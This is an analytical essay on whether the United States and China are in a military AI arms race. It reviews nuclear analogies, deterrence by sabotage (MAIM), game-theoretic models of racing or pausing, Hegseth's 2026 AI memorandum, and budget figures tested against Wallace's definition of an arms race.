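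All the models described here also have only two players, and adding a third can change the outcome. Suppose three countries each have a brake of 1 and react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone would reach a stable level of arms, because 0.6 × 0.6 is less than 1. With all three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction of 1.2 exceeds its brake and arming keeps growing. A deal between the United States and China might therefore fail if both were also reacting to Russia.

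There is not yet enough information to try the equations on military AI. Even the Pentagon lacks a full picture of what the American services are developing, and outsiders know less about China. To estimate how strongly each country reacts to the other, a researcher would need comparable figures for both over many years. Budgets might still be a poor measure, because two armies could spend the same amount on AI and end up with software of very different quality.

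## Treating AI like nuclear weapons

Officials and strategists lack the data to test an arms-race model on military AI, so they tend to argue from a precedent, usually the nuclear bomb. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to block state laws that conflict with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance".

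The nuclear precedent can also support the case against an AI arms race. People who want a race point to the early 1940s, when the United States feared that Germany would build the bomb first. The historian Niall Ferguson looks instead to the late 1950s and early 1960s, when both superpowers had the bomb and came close to using it during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They later agreed to limit nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and the size of their arsenals. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a similar détente based on AI arms control.

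The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons contains three separate claims: that AI will give states decisive power, that whoever gets it first wins, and that rivals can deter one another. AI could give states great power without rewarding the first to have it. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. The second and third claims also conflict, because the leader's advantage is not decisive if rivals can still deter it once it has the technology.

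In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the first state would win only if AI improved its forces very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. AI would also have to remove those rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman doubt that AI spreading gradually through an economy would do this, so they confine their argument to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Nobody has shown that superintelligence would meet both conditions.

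### How AI differs from the bomb

AI most closely resembles nuclear weapons in its need for particular raw materials. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and a leading AI model needs very large numbers of advanced chips, many of which come from Taiwan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments track chips much as they track uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. But chip controls mostly limit who can train a model. A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and a developer who publishes one cannot take it back.

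Counting warheads and missiles is also much easier than measuring AI's abilities. Rendall and colleagues point out that even specialists' measurements are imprecise, so two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. That is dangerous in a crisis, because both might expect to win.

Civilian use may be the biggest obstacle to copying nuclear arms control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that an AI inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would expose military and commercial secrets, because military and civilian AI look almost the same and AI is used throughout both sectors. They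 call this the "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks, rather than limit AI itself.

It is harder to say which technology is easier to keep secret. The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme, while companies do most AI development and advertise what they achieve. Vaynman and Volpe expect this to continue. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) are less sure. They suggest that AI could make important discoveries inside a small data centre that outsiders would struggle to notice. It might also work out a rival's technical secrets without spying, much as outside researchers independently discovered public-key cryptography after British intelligence had invented it and kept it secret.

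AI will probably spread faster than nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have after eighty years. Vaynman and Volpe expect the United States and China to reach each important stage of AI at about the same time, and cite the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek despite American export controls. Having the technology does not guarantee a military advantage, though. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used it more systematically in the Second.

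Nuclear scientists also understood what they were building better than AI developers do. Before the first test, some feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations put the risk below that. No one can calculate the equivalent risk for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race would accept a risk above 10 per cent. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

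Finally, AI has no real equivalent of second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. North Korea has a tiny economy compared with America's and thousands fewer warheads, but it can deter an invasion because some of its weapons would probably survive. A state can therefore have enough nuclear weapons to deter a much stronger rival, but it is much less clear how much AI would be enough, and some analysts doubt that an AI race has an end point.

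### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

AI would upset nuclear deterrence if it let one state destroy another's weapons before they could be launched, or shoot down nearly all of them afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon argues in another essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI is unlikely to do either.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could test the whole plan in advance. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance for each launcher, there would be a 10 per cent chance that at least one survived, perhaps with several warheads.

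The defender can also respond by building decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon repeats a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Missile defence can also be circumvented, because a nuclear weapon does not have to arrive on a missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

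Pruet and colleagues worry more about the pace of change. They imagine AI making research on submarine detection ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. One possible advance is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. AI shows some promise in the search for one, but Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

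Fearon is more convincing about a complete disarming strike, because the attacker needs near-perfect success and the defender does not. But the OpenAI scenario shows how AI could make existing forces more vulnerable faster than governments can replace them. Governments would then probably build more weapons and decoys, as Fearon expects, so AI may do more to increase nuclear spending than to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

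Fear could still cause harm even if Fearon is right. RAND researcher Karl Mueller, who also wrote one of the essays, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. A government that wrongly thought its missiles were about to become useless might fire early in a crisis, or let software decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automated launch system called "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to a weaker nuclear state that is falling behind, even though the United States and China have said that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

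### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the nuclear comparison but reject a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that its data centres would be visible to satellites and vulnerable to attack, and that China would respond before the project was finished. They propose a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

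The argument starts with a state watching its rival build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI itself may threaten everyone. Either way, the watching state has a reason to wreck the project. A government that expects this should not start such a project, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this position.

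The main trigger for sabotage would be an attempt to gain lasting dominance through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if these copies together sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade's work in a year. Ordinary AI services are not supposed to be targets, but it is hard to distinguish them from projects that are, and in their account a project is in danger if any rival thinks its risk unacceptable. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI coding tools may already have begun an early version of this recursion.

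Escalation would begin with espionage against developers' phones, messages and offices. Saboteurs might then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the problems looked accidental. If hidden methods failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Physical attacks on data centres and power stations would follow, and then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary.

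For this to work, rivals must be able to see enough of each other's projects to tell a superintelligence programme from a customer chatbot. They must also know that the other side is willing to sabotage, and recognise a limited attack as limited. Hendrycks and colleagues think spies could learn a lot by exploiting a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack. They would add inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a site's code and report only whether it complies. They also want large data centres built far from cities, and an understanding that nobody will fortify them. They model this on the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

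Under mutual assured destruction, a state can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate after an attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state has to sabotage its rival's project before it succeeds, so it has a reason to hurry if it thinks the rival is close to finishing. MAIM also requires both sides' AI projects to be vulnerable, whereas nuclear deterrence works best when both sides' weapons are safe from attack.

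Critics have raised several objections to the proposal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers this by arguing that underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars and still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. This is a good argument against bunkers, but better computer security might cost far less.

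Rendall and colleagues question whether threats of physical attack are credible. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China risking war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that a state facing permanent domination will take large risks, and that most sabotage would be much milder than a missile strike.

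Milder sabotage is easier to deny, but Mueller notes that a state cannot easily deter a secret attack by threatening to retaliate, because it may not know whom to punish. The side that is losing may also welcome an exchange of sabotage if it expects its rival to lose more. China might not want to attack at all if it thought it could copy American advances and put them to use faster.

The argument also depends on the pace of AI progress. Pruet and colleagues compare AI that improves gradually with AI that suddenly gives the leader a decisive advantage. They find that the laggard loses more by attacking than by waiting if progress is gradual, but may prefer to attack early if it is sudden. MAIM is therefore most relevant when progress is sudden, which is also when it is most dangerous. It is more convincing as a warning against an openly announced race for superintelligence than as a description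 of a stable peace.

### When a pause serves a state's own interests

Even without sabotage, a state might hold back because superintelligence could destroy it along with its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. Two of the paper's authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, so the model's assumptions need close attention.

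The model has four main variables. The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state leads the other. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing a safe race is no worse than winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of a safe win. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far chance can overcome a lead.

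If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A winner that paused is always safe. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so its chance of a safe outcome, s, is 0.85. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where s′ is the rival's chance of a safe outcome. A state that races against a pausing rival also multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ.

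Suppose two states are equal, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent. Pausing together is worth 0.5 to each. Racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which falls below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is already racing, pausing is better only when C exceeds about 8.9. This threshold is much higher because a state that pauses alone barely makes itself safer. The racing rival will probably win, so the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent.

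These thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In "Preemption", C is low and both states race. In "Trust", each state will pause if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. In "Safe Harmony", C is high enough that the only stable outcome is for both to pause. "Subversion" arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it can probably win safely, while the laggard races because taking the risk gives it the best chance of winning. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest, "Subversion" occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

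The results depend heavily on the assumed 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate for human extinction in those surveys is nearer 5 per cent, though many researchers give at least a 10 per cent chance to a wider range of disasters. The risk also appears in the formula for B, so assuming a higher risk also makes racing faster. The table gives the value of C above which one of two equal states should pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The last two columns keep the speed gain at its original level.

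| Risk from racing | Rival pauses | Rival races | Rival pauses, fixed speed gain | Rival races, fixed speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

In the original model, a higher risk makes a state less willing to pause while a rival races, but if the speed gained by taking more risk is fixed, a higher risk makes the state more willing to pause. Nobody knows how much speed a developer gains by taking more risk, so the model can't predict how a government that fears the risk would respond to a reckless rival.

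In the model, one state still builds superintelligence safely and wins even if both pause, so a pause is not quite a moratorium. If instead nobody builds it during a pause, and each state values that outcome at 0.5, a state that cheats wins for certain, and C has to exceed 2.3 rather than 1.6 to deter it. If a state values the pause at zero, C has to exceed 5.7. Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier in the model, but only because it makes the winner more random and reduces the gain from speed. The model leaves out the possibility that superintelligence cannot be built.

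C also depends on what a government fears. If a government considers defeat by its rival as bad as human extinction, its C is zero when W = 1, and it will race. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, citing the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. More recent evidence is mixed. The United States has since dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute, and Ferguson puts the institute's budget at just $10 million.

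Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. People who want a race say superintelligence would defeat any army. If so, losing control of it would be disastrous for the state that built it, rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished, and the few people who controlled it could take over their own country. A rational state should therefore prefer that nobody builds it, which makes the situation a stag hunt, or what they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

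They also argue that a treaty could work even if checks on compliance were far from perfect. Their payoff table gives 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. The table reverses the payoffs for one-sided restraint, but their text implies 2 for the state that races alone and 0 for its rival. On those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. But one of their examples requires much more confidence. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it races, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Adding the danger of war would lower that threshold, but the table still understates how much trust restraint requires.

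Katzke and Futerman think satellites could spot a superintelligence project because it would need the largest data centres. They admit this might stop working if developers could spread training across many sites or use fewer chips. These data centres can also serve ordinary customers, which raises the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe of telling military and civilian AI apart.

### Promising not to use a lead

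If a treaty fails and one state pulls ahead, that state could still try to convince its rivals that it will not destroy them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in 2025 that states "cannot trust" rivals not to use superintelligence against them. But Patell and Guest think the United States might be able to earn some of that trust, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses signalling games to work out how.

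In a signalling game, one side knows its own intentions and the other has to infer them from the first side's actions. Suppose an American government promises to respect other countries' sovereignty and would face a penalty K for breaking that promise. If an aggressive government could gain G by using superintelligence against its rivals, the promise restrains it only if K is greater than G. Otherwise it can make the same promise as a peaceful government, wait until it has the technology and then break its promise. K may be small because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and defeated countries could do little in response.

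A promise has two further problems. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that matters today might seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. A peaceful president may be followed by an aggressive one, or become more ambitious as total dominance comes within reach.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make an attack very difficult or impossible instead of just discouraging it. One idea is hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain abilities. The strongest guarantees depend on technology that does not exist.

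Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure about the threat. Suppose China sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain that advantage, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then try to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 12.5 per cent. If American promises halved only the last figure, the risk would fall to about 6 per cent, which might be enough to keep China from attacking. But officials push all three figures up when they keep announcing that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world.

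### Why this does not apply to drones

The arguments for restraint on superintelligence depend on a catastrophe that would hurt the winner as well as the loser, so they do not apply to drones or targeting software. A state that builds better attack drones may start a war or provoke its neighbours, but the drones are not expected to escape and destroy the country that made them.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the risk of catastrophe is zero and the speed gain is unchanged, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It raises a state's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to 82 per cent if the rival pauses, and from 18 to 50 per cent if the rival races. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the same as if both race, so stopping together only saves them money, which the model does not count.

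Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and other narrow military systems. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter superintelligence projects but regard mass production of drones as nearly inevitable for any state that wants to defend itself.

Narrow military AI does carry some shared dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate a small mistake before any human can step in. They compare it to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Governments can reduce that risk while still buying the weapons, by setting up crisis hotlines and requiring human approval for the most serious attacks.

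## The rivalry between the United States and China

Whether the United States and China stop building military AI depends more on what each government believes about the other than on fear of the technology. Drones and targeting software do not put the country that builds them at risk of destruction, so such fear is unlikely to make either government stop. Over about a decade, officials in both countries have come to justify their military AI by pointing to the other country's.

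### How each side came to cite the other

In November 2014 the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched a search for new military technology, which became known as the Third Offset Strategy. An offset uses better technology to make up for an enemy's larger numbers. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and on precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s, to balance larger Soviet armies. Hagel argued that China and Russia had modernised their forces while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. His deputy, Robert Work, made autonomy and AI the centre of the new strategy.

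In March 2016, days after the program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College wrote on the Chinese military's news site that AI would change the rules of war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites Chen when discussing the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make decisions.

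In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which described AI as "a new focus of international competition". The plan set goals for China to match the world's leaders by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerned industry, health care, cities and other civilian uses, but it also called for AI to support military command, simulation and equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

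The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority". The Chinese military expects "informatized" warfare, which depends on networks and precision weapons, to be followed by "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes command, sensing and weapons. In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities" at the Communist Party's congress.

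The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy cited Chinese and Russian investment as a reason to move faster. American politicians later applied the argument to civilian AI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who used competition with China to argue against European-style regulation.

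These texts show that each government watched the other, but they are weak evidence that either would have spent less without a rival. China's 2017 plan also followed a run of commercial successes in AI, and would have made economic sense even without the Third Offset.

On 3 September 2025, China displayed some of its uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing marking 80 years since Japan's defeat. They included very large underwater drones, four-legged robots and jet aircraft designed to fly beside crewed fighters. Spectators at a parade cannot tell how much a machine does without a human operator. Experts quoted in Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) thought the extent of China's military AI was still unclear despite such displays.

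It is hard to isolate an American response to the parade, because the timing of later US moves fits both a reaction to China and a plan already under way. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had ordered a rapid expansion of drone buying in July 2025, citing the war in Ukraine and the millions of cheap drones that America's adversaries make each year. The Pentagon's AI strategy followed in January 2026. In April the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its drone office, DAWG, apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

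### The memorandum of January 2026

Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a six-page memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He never mentions China, referring only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", though a classified annex may be more specific. He says the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector. That explanation is closer to the technological imperative, in which armed forces adopt each advance as it arrives, than to action and reaction between rivals.

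Hegseth argues for speed because commercial models improve quickly. An army using a model several months old gives up abilities that its enemy may have. Since better models keep arriving, no single purchase secures a lasting advantage. The advantage goes to the force that can adopt each new model, learn from using it and adjust before the enemy does. Hegseth expects this to last "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He tells officials to treat adoption rates and cycle times as decisive.

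Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what its designers and users intend. He does not define the term, estimate either risk or distinguish between uses of AI.

The ranking is easiest to defend for office work, where a model that misreads a maintenance report does little harm and users can correct the mistake. Hegseth relies on learning from such mistakes when he asks for "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". But he applies the same ranking to AI agents that will help with tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. A mistake there could kill the wrong people before anyone learned from it.

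The argument also depends on how much of its lead the United States would lose by being careful. Hegseth writes that the country is already ahead, and a country that is ahead can usually tolerate some delay. He could answer that a lead disappears quickly when new models come out every few months. Either way, he would need to show how much time a particular safety check takes, and the memorandum contains no such figures.

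Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" come first. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for planning and attack, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant applies AI to deterrence, though its description is vague. GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents automates the department's administration.

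Hegseth attached deadlines to most of his orders:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Each military department, command and agency picks at least three more AI projects to speed up | 30 days |
| Each service chief and combatant commander appoints an AI integration lead | 30 days |
| The chief digital and AI office sets benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models | 90 days |
| New AI contracts allow "any lawful use" | 180 days |
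| The seven leading projects hold first demonstrations with users | Six months |
| Suppliers make new models available to the armed forces | 30 days after each public release |

The memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with obstacles to hiring, contracting and data sharing. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not set in law. An office that refuses a request for its data has seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomy face a review of their funding.

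Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" in a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave the digital and AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast the leading projects deploy AI. The memorandum also asks for measures of how much the AI is used and how it affects missions, but not for a count of errors or accidents. Officials tend to improve what their superiors measure, so this omission may matter more than the sentence about alignment.

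### Wallace's test

Hegseth's memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" in passing, and the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) presents a plan for government supercomputers as a way to win it. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a stricter definition. In an arms race, two or more countries' military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of competition between them, not domestic pressures. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and may reach 20 or 25 per cent.

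Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied this definition to AI in 2021. He thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and connected policies, but that spending on AI was far too small. Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 per cent of the total. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, he put the share at about 1 per cent and said, "That's not even a priority."

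Scharre's percentage is AI's share of the budget at one moment, whereas Wallace's thresholds apply to growth in the whole budget. The share limits how much AI could have contributed to that growth. If spending on AI research had doubled in a year from 0.7 per cent of the budget, it would have increased the budget by only 0.7 per cent. But AI's share could still be small if a race had just begun.

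American spending has changed a great deal since then, so the test is worth repeating. The Pentagon received $861.9 billion in 2025 and $1,009.1 billion in 2026, and has asked for $1,450 billion for 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the increase at about 42 per cent, though the more detailed overview gives 44. The figures below use these totals for the United States and Beijing's official budgets for China, and are not adjusted for inflation.

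| Military spending | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| United States, 2026 | 17% |
| United States, 2027, if Congress grants the whole request | 44% |
| United States, 2027, if Congress provides $1.1 trillion | 9% |
| China, 2025 | 7.2% |
| China, 2026 | About 7% |

If American prices rose by 3 per cent, the increase for 2026 was about 14 per cent in real terms, which is above Wallace's threshold. China's growth is faster than he considered normal but below the level of an arms race. Consumer prices in China have barely risen in recent years, so inflation makes little difference to the Chinese figures.

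China's official budget leaves out some military spending. The Pentagon estimated that the true total for 2024 was 40 to 90 per cent higher than the published one. This omission would affect the test only if the hidden spending were growing faster than the published spending. At 7 per cent a year, spending still doubles in about ten years, so China's armed forces are growing quickly even if this is not an arms race in Wallace's sense.

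Wallace's condition that both countries' spending must surge at the same time is hard to meet even with older figures. From 2011 to 2015, China's official budget grew by more than 10 per cent every year while American military spending fell. Now the American budget is rising faster than the Chinese one. The two countries could be reacting to each other very slowly, or each could be setting its budget according to its own economy and politics.

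The American figure for 2027 is also only a request. The Pentagon wants $350 billion of it to be "mandatory" money, approved outside the annual spending bills. Congress would provide this through a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI, drones and the Golden Dome missile shield among the priorities the Pentagon proposed to fund this way. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators responsible for military spending were already sceptical in June. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026).

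The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, including almost $69 billion that the Pentagon had wanted as mandatory funding. If Congress stops at about that total, American spending will grow by around 6 per cent after inflation, a rate back below Wallace's threshold.

Even in the full request, much of the growth would have causes other than AI or China. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots $46.0 billion to AI infrastructure, about a tenth of the total proposed increase. It also includes $113.1 billion for the defence industry and its supplies, and $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other facilities. Some of the industrial money does concern China, because it would reduce American dependence on minerals from rival countries, but the repairs have no such connection. The budget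 presentation also promises hundreds of thousands of jobs, which would remain attractive domestically even if any rivalry ended.

War is another cause. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies higher spending by citing the combined threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It adds that operations in 2026 exposed how few munitions the United States had in stock. Rogers, quoted by Newsroom America, thought any smaller reconciliation bill would have to fill the gap that Venezuela and Iran had left in military funding.

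AI's share of the American budget depends on the same vote in Congress. The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect its forces, which is 4 per cent of the full request. Of this, $46.0 billion is mandatory money for the "AI Arsenal" of data centres and supercomputers. Without it, at most $12.5 billion would remain, or 1.1 per cent of a $1.1 trillion budget. This share, which includes command networks but excludes most of the software inside drones, is close to Scharre's figure.

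AI spending may be growing much faster than total military spending. An increase from $5 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2027 would average 14 per cent a year, and an increase to $58.5 billion would average 42 per cent. These comparisons are rough because the categories differ. Wallace's test uses only total military spending, so it could miss an AI arms race that is too small to show up in that total.

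China publishes no comparable figure for AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, uses Chinese military purchasing records to estimate that China spent at least $1.6 billion a year on military AI, a little under 1 per cent of its official defence budget at the time. The two countries therefore seem to have spent similarly small shares of their defence budgets on AI around 2020. It is unclear whether China's share has grown since. On the available evidence, the rivalry fails Wallace's test because only one side's total spending has surged, and AI accounts for little of that surge.

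### Other ways to describe the competition

Some critics would reject the term "arms race" regardless of how much the two countries spend. James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that AI is a software tool rather than a weapon, that no one can count it like battleships, and that companies develop it mainly to make money. He points out that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

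This is a good objection to calling all AI investment an arms race, since most of that investment is civilian. It is weaker against the AI Arsenal, whose buildings and chips would be owned by a government and could be counted by an analyst. A defender of the term could also say that beliefs matter more than definitions, because a government that is sure it is in an arms race may act accordingly, as Britain did during its false alarm of 1909.

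In 2021 Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, which can leave both sides worse off even if they spend little. In the First World War, Germany developed chemical weapons partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained a great military advantage. AI could likewise change war in a way that every country regrets.

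A security dilemma explains most when both sides mainly want to be safe, but China also wants Taiwan. Xi has told his forces to be ready to take the island by 2027. If he would attack once he thought he could win, American military AI might prevent a war by making him doubt that he could, and reassuring him could be dangerous. But China might also see these weapons as part of a plan to keep it weak. A government can want territory and be afraid at the same time, so the security dilemma probably describes part of the rivalry.

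Scharre later argued that the two countries are in an "adoption competition". In the 80,000 Hours interview he supposed that leading American companies were six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, while the American armed forces were at least five years behind the companies. On those numbers, a one-year lead in the laboratory matters very little, and the advantage goes to the military that finds better uses for AI and reorganises itself around them.

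The Industrial Revolution offers some support. Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by only 7 per cent. Hegseth's memorandum uses the language of an arms race, but it also fits this description better because it measures success by adoption rates. But if his 30-day rule for new models works, it will undermine Scharre's argument, because an army one month behind the companies instead of five years would benefit from almost all of a one-year lead.

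Computing capacity is the strongest reason to think the rivalry depends on more than adoption. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but Scharre also thinks the United States has a "massive advantage" in computing power. He attributes it partly to the chip designer Nvidia and to American technology that Chinese firms cannot easily replace.

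Chips matter for using AI as well as for developing it. If two armies have the same model for analysing drone footage, but one has ten times as many chips to run it on, that army can examine ten times as much footage, however well the other is organised. The advantage is smaller for terminal guidance, which needs only a modest chip on the drone. It could also be lost, because Taiwan makes many of the most advanced chips and lies about 100 miles from China.

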